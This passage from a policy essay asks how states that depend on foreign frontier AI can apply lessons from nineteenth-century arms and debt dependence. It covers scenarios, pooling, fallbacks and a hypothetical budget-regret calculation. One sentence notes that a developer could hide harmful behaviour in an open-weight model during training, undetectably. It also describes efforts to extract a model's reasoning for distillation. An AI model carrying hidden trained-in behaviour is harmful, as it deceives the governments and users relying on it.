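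Dependence was much harder to reverse once foreign creditors had first claim on important taxes. The government then lacked the money to replace its suppliers, and the creditors' governments had a reason to oppose any change that put repayment at risk. Turkey and China regained control of their courts and tariffs only after wars and revolutions had replaced the old governments.

The evidence for the revenue claim is fairly strong, because the Ottoman Empire, China and Egypt all fit it despite having very different governments. The claim about the three conditions is more tentative, because it rests mainly on Japan, with some support from Siam, and the cases that suggested it cannot also test it independently.

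Greece, a case outside the seven, shows that foreign control of revenue did not always prevent a state from growing stronger, especially when its creditors' governments had little reason to hold it back. After the Ottomans defeated Greece in 1897, foreign creditors gained control of several of its taxes, but it still won large territories in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. It had no foreign courts to remove, and several of the powers were friendly to it.

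## Choosing a response for a state that relies on foreign AI

Nineteenth-century experience can guide a government today only as far as AI resembles the ships, rifles and loans of that time. Five differences affect how much of that experience applies.

### Where AI differs from nineteenth-century arms

A buyer kept a warship after delivery, and Germany could not disable China's two battleships once they had left the country. A customer who uses a model over the internet keeps nothing when the service ends, and Leicht points out that a country can't stockpile AI capability. The old warning to prepare for a supplier's withdrawal therefore applies more strongly to AI services than it did to ships.

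Owning the equipment reduces this danger but does not remove it. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) gives the example of Britain's F-35 fighters. The British government insists that the aircraft have no "off switch", but in a serious dispute Washington could withhold software updates and spare parts, and the fleet would slowly lose its value. A licensed model running on a ministry's own machines would also lose value without updates.

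The AI frontier also moves much faster than naval technology did. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

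A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If that continued, the horizon would double thirteen times while a government spent four years building its own model. Nobody knows whether the pace will last, and it may increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's own contribution to the research.

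The speed of AI progress makes it less likely that a state can buy foreign technology, learn from it and eventually match the supplier. Japan took 45 years to get from Verny's contract to its first home-built battleship. Learning by watching is also harder now. Japanese engineers could stand in a British yard while it built their ship, whereas Anthropic made METR leave out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. The pace of AI also makes the example of China's northern fleet more relevant. The fleet received no new major ships after 1888 and was short of modern guns by 1894. An AI system that nobody updates could fall that far behind within a year.

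Private ownership does little to set AI suppliers apart from earlier arms suppliers, since Vickers, Krupp and Mauser were also private firms. One difference is that the British navy of 1914 had its own expertise, designing its own battleships and building many of them in state dockyards. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies now hold most of the knowledge of what new models can do, which makes even their home governments dependent on them.

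The companies also have their own reasons to restrict access. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, notes among other examples that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to customers it had approved. Anthropic, it adds, tightened its checks on research organisations and start-ups to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A dependent state therefore has to consider what the company might do as well as what the company's government might do, so the historical question of who can cut off supply matters slightly more.

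Many dependent states are allies of their main supplier. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe buy from the United States, which has promised to defend them, whereas Qing China bought from countries that had invaded it. The warnings about conquest and foreign tax collectors therefore apply much less to these allies, and Japan's alliance with Britain is a better precedent for them than the Ottoman debt. Yet Britain's alliance with the United States did not exempt it from the American order of June 2026. CNAS (2026) had already noted in February that many governments were hedging against Washington changing the rules or using their dependence as leverage. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that by mid-October the American government had still not published its framework for approving new models, so it was unclear whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

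Finally, anyone can copy published weights. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model has an exact copy within hours, whereas a gunsmith who took a Mauser rifle apart still lacked the machine tools to make another. The lesson that a state must learn to manufacture what it needs therefore does not apply to models that are already public, but it still applies to the next generation of models and to the chips that models run on.

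Free weights can come with other kinds of dependence. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) compares them to Huawei's telecoms business, with the weights given away to sell the products around them. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe could replace one dependency with another. That is a good argument against buying Chinese cloud services and support along with the weights, but a weaker one against a government running the weights on its own machines with its own staff. Even then, a developer could have hidden harmful behaviour in the model during training, and researchers can't yet reliably detect it.

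### Four scenarios for dependent states

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that a government's best strategy depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. The government can't control either factor, and together they give four scenarios.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
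| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for dependent states. One company or a few build systems that others can't easily copy, because they need enormous computing power and the developers have learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to limit who may use models with strong military and cyber abilities. Allied governments may get some access, but the public does not. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a dependent state's best protection here may be supplying something the American AI industry needs.

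When the gap between the best models and the next best is small, suppliers have much less power, because a customer who loses access to one model can switch to another that is nearly as good. Countries then differ mainly in how well their organisations use models that almost everyone can get. They have years to adapt if progress is slow, but if it is fast they have to change schools, ministries and companies while the technology is still changing. A large gap with slow progress lets suppliers rank their customers, but it also gives a determined group of states more time to catch up.

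The two variables are linked, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. One link is that a constant delay becomes a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. Suppose open models stay six months behind the best closed ones. If the time horizon doubles once a year, the closed models can complete tasks 1.4 times as long as the open models can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they can complete tasks 3.2 times as long.

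Progress is clearly fast at present, but whether the gap counts as large depends on the task. An open model a few months behind the frontier can translate a ministry's documents well, but the same delay may matter a great deal to a team looking for software flaws before attackers find them. One government could therefore face Transform or Die in its tax office and Chokepoint World in its cyber agency.

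The gap could grow if developers got better at stopping distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The company responded by preventing users from editing the record of a conversation, because such edits had helped people extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October the American government had not generally banned Chinese open models or put any company on its main trade blacklist over the alleged copying.

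The gap would also grow if companies stopped publishing strong models or governments forbade it. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, from October 2026, treats that possibility as a question of AI sovereignty. Consensus Drift reports that of 40 government-backed language-model projects that disclosed how they were built, 19 started from an open-weight model and another four combined this with training from scratch. If the releases stopped, those 23 projects could keep the models they had but would have no newer open-weight models to build on.

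### Importing on negotiated terms

Leicht thinks most dependent states should import frontier AI under long-term agreements that protect them against price rises and shortages. He also recommends that they prepare for a complete cutoff with a few secure national data centres for defence and intelligence, and a developer somewhat behind the frontier in a dependable allied country. He suggests that France's Mistral could be that developer for several European states.

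His best argument is that attackers will have models close to the frontier, whether stolen, jailbroken or open, so a defender that uses clearly weaker ones puts itself at a disadvantage. Companies face similar competition in markets where a small lead is enough to win. Even an ordinary ministry may need good models to handle the volume of legal challenges and applications that other people can produce with AI.

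He also warns that national AI champions fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million euros into one will hear that the work is going well, and will treat each new shock as a reason to wait another year. It may then make its own ministries and companies use the champion's weaker product to create demand. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Japan's history partly supports this, because Japanese firms and arsenals benefited from foreign techniques for decades before they originated many of their own.

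The main objection is that an agreement with a company is only as reliable as the policy of that company's government. Leicht concedes that importers can't remove the risk of a cutoff, but argues that a country which ran its whole economy on home-built models would go broke before the emergency came. That is a convincing case against replacing every foreign service, but it leaves open how much a state should spend on replacing the few it could not do without.

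Importers also need something to bargain with, though there is less agreement about this. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that allies help the United States compete with China in return for continued access, but admits that it is hard to see what Britain could do if the Americans later broke the deal. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a chokepoint gives leverage only to a state that can endure American retaliation, which few could. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that a country may be able to threaten to cut off supplies only once before its customers find other suppliers. These objections apply less to a country that trades steady supplies for steady access, because it doesn't lose that leverage by using it.

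### Pooling resources

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers share what needs scale and handle the rest nationally. They would jointly pay for large training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets. Each country would decide for itself how to use the results.

Brookings would have them concentrate on AI for physical systems such as power grids, hospitals, railways and ports, where a regulator may refuse a Chinese controller at any price. It advises against building another general chatbot because cheap Chinese open models have weakened the commercial case for one. China would be hard to beat in ordinary factory automation, since it accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Japan, South Korea and Europe have decades of data from their own factories, and companies there could train shared models without moving the raw data off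 their sites.

Public purchasing is the most promising part of the plan. Governments would commit in advance to buy from one another's suppliers, which would give those firms revenue they could borrow against. China's Fuzhou shipyard had engineers who could build an armoured ship but lacked steady orders, a problem the commitments are meant to prevent.

Japan has already started a national project of this type. Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robotics and industry. But it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on the United States for hardware. Brookings suggests that partners could jointly stockpile chips and keep open-weight models as a fallback. A stockpile would protect them for a few years, until the chips became outdated.

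The biggest difficulty is money. Brookings estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds can provide tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with at most 10 billion euros of public money. It hopes private investors will add 20 billion or more. Five American companies may spend over 700 billion dollars on data centres and other investment in 2026 alone. Europe could borrow more, but every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget, and those states already compete over where to put the data centres.

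Washington might also respond by attaching conditions to chip exports. Brookings advises the partners to expect this and to present the project as a way to make shared supply chains more resilient. That might persuade an American government worried mainly about China, but it would be less persuasive to one that wanted allies to depend on American products.

### The Meiji argument for national models

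*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national AI models using the example of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a steelworks because the country had almost no iron ore and little capital. President Park Chung-hee, who was inspired by the Meiji Restoration, went ahead anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling the resulting company, POSCO, the world's most efficient steel producer. The essay concludes that a country partly creates its own comparative advantage, and compares middle powers without frontier AI to sailing ships facing steam.

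Its proposal is more modest than that comparison suggests. Access to American frontier models would remain the priority. A state-backed laboratory would build open models a little behind them, as a fallback that is always available and as a base for companies and security services. With a better fallback, the country would also lose less by refusing bad terms, which would strengthen its position in negotiations.

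The last argument is the strongest. The historical parallel is weaker because Meiji Japan and POSCO both had willing foreign teachers, while today's leading AI companies try to keep their methods secret. Japanese steelmakers advised POSCO, and Japanese money helped pay for its plant. Steelmaking also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, but AI is changing quickly.

The essay also chooses two successes as its examples. The Ottoman arsenal was trying to create an advantage too when it built the ironclad *Hamidiye*, but it spent almost twenty years on the ship and ended up with an obsolete one.

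There is a further problem with the essay's argument that states need frontier access in fields where small differences in ability decide who wins. In those fields, a national model that trails the frontier would lose to an opponent with the best model. It would still be much better than no model during a cutoff, so the argument supports a national model as insurance, provided that it is better than the open models the state could download for free.

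### Combining models and finding substitutes

A state can also avoid relying on any single model. On 22 June 2026, ten days after the American order, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched Fugu, a system that divides a job among several models and combines their answers. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Sovereign AI After Fugu* argues that Japan could become more resilient by controlling this coordinating layer. If one supplier stopped providing its model, the system would send that model's share of the work to another. Sakana says Fugu's strongest version matches or approaches Fable 5, but the institute says this claim needs independent testing.

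The protection depends on whether the suppliers are likely to fail together. Suppose a system can use two frontier models, and each has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable during a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. If a single American order would stop both, the chance is 10 percent, and the second model adds no protection. A combination that includes a model running on the state's own machines is therefore much safer than one made up entirely of American services. The institute accepts that a system like Fugu would still depend on the models it uses and on access to computing power.

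Allas starts from the observation that most products have substitutes, and describes four kinds:

- a similar product, such as synthetic vanillin in place of vanilla from Madagascar
- another way to make the same thing, such as a second industrial process for white pigment
- an older technology, such as a paper map in place of satellite navigation
- domestic production from scratch, which may take years and cost a great deal

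She treats sovereignty as insurance. A government should compare its price with the probability of losing supply and the cost of switching to the next-best option. Unlike ordinary insurance, it may bring benefits even if the country never loses supply, because people gain skills and the country gains bargaining power.

This is a useful corrective to plans that try to make everything at home. But her everyday substitutes aren't used against an opponent. A driver with a paper map arrives a little late, while a cyber defender with last year's model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with this year's. Allas's test works best together with the question in *Against Comparative Advantage* of whether a rival would have something better. A government could use older or open models where slower work is acceptable, and pay for reserved access or its own capacity where a small disadvantage could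 be disastrous.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a mid-sized American ally has 4 billion euros to spend over five years. It can divide the money among four uses:

- **Fallback:** open-weight models on national machines, with staff who rehearse the switch
- **Skills:** a testing institute, training, and engineers placed in ministries and utilities
- **Bargaining assets:** an industry that the American AI sector needs, such as specialised chip materials
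- **Pooled model:** a share in a frontier model built with other allies

The table gives the benefit of the first billion spent on each use. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Points from the first €1 billion | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Skills | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Bargaining assets | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
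| Pooled model | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The fallback scores low in Chokepoint World because open models are far behind there. The pooled model does best in Tiered Access, where slow progress gives it time to catch up. A second billion spent on the same use adds half as many points as the first, and further spending adds none.

Since nobody knows which scenario will arrive, the government could choose the split with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between a split's score in a scenario and the best possible score there. For example, a split with 2 billion for skills, 1 billion for the fallback and 1 billion for bargaining assets scores 125 in Chokepoint World, with 30 + 15 for skills, 20 for the fallback and 60 for bargaining assets. The best split for that scenario puts 2 billion into bargaining assets and 1 billion each into skills and the fallback. It scores 60 + 30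 for bargaining assets, 30 for skills and 20 for the fallback, or 140 in total, so the first split's regret is 15.

There are 19 ways to divide 4 billion euros into whole billions without wasting any. The next table gives the regret for six of them, including the best.

| Split, in billions of euros | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
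| Skills 2, fallback 1, bargaining 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 on each use | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Fallback 2, skills 1, bargaining 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Bargaining 2, skills 1, fallback 1 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Skills 2, fallback 2 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 65 | 65 |
| Pooled model 2, skills 1, fallback 1 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

On these numbers, the government should spend half the money on skills and divide the rest between the fallback and bargaining assets. The worst splits in the table spend nothing on bargaining assets and would do badly in Chokepoint World. Mixed budgets do well partly because of the assumption that the first billion spent on each use achieves the most.

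### How the answer shifts

Each of the disputed points about strategy corresponds to a number in the example, so changing the number shows how much the dispute matters.

| Changed assumption | Best split, in billions of euros | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Skills 2, fallback 1, bargaining 1 | 15 |
| Bargaining assets are worth half as much | Skills 2, fallback 1, bargaining 1 | 15 |
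| Bargaining assets are worth a quarter as much, or nothing | Skills 2, fallback 1, pooled model 1 | 10 |
| The fallback is worth half as much | Skills 2, bargaining 2 | 15 |
| The pooled model reaches the frontier | 1 on each use | 20 |
| Losses in Chokepoint World count double | Bargaining 2, skills 1, fallback 1 | 25 |

A government with some doubts about its leverage should still pay for it. But if it thinks bargaining assets are worth less than about 45 percent of their original scores, it should move that billion to the pooled model. The fallback could lose half its value if companies stopped publishing strong open models, and the government would then do better to bargain for access to closed ones.

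In the fifth row, the first billion euros spent on the pooled model earns 60 points instead of 30 in Tiered Access and 50 instead of 10 in Chokepoint World. That would be a very good result for a project that has not started, and one country can't achieve it alone. Its billion euros would be well under 1 percent of the roughly 500 billion dollars that Leicht thinks such a model would cost, so the country should pay only if enough partners commit at the same time.

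The last row reflects a weakness in the method. Adding up points gives a lost point the same weight in every scenario, but losing access to AI in Chokepoint World could threaten a country's security, while a slow start in Adopt for Advantage might only reduce its growth. A government that considers the loss of access more serious should put more into bargaining assets. Minimising regret also ignores probabilities. If the government were confident that open models would stay close to the frontier, it would have less reason to insure itself against Chokepoint World.

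Skills receive at least 1 billion euros in every row, because they help a country use whichever models it can get. That result comes from the hypothetical scores, and a government with a strong testing institute and experienced engineers might gain less from spending more on skills.

The uses also differ in how long they take. A ministry can install servers for a fallback within months if it can buy the chips, but an industry that foreign AI companies rely on may take a decade to build. Winter-Levy and colleagues give the example of Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone needed its chips for AI. The government in the example could therefore commit its money for bargaining assets first and release the rest in stages. Each year it could check how quickly the time horizon was doubling and how far open models trailed on its own most important tasks, then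 adjust the later payments.
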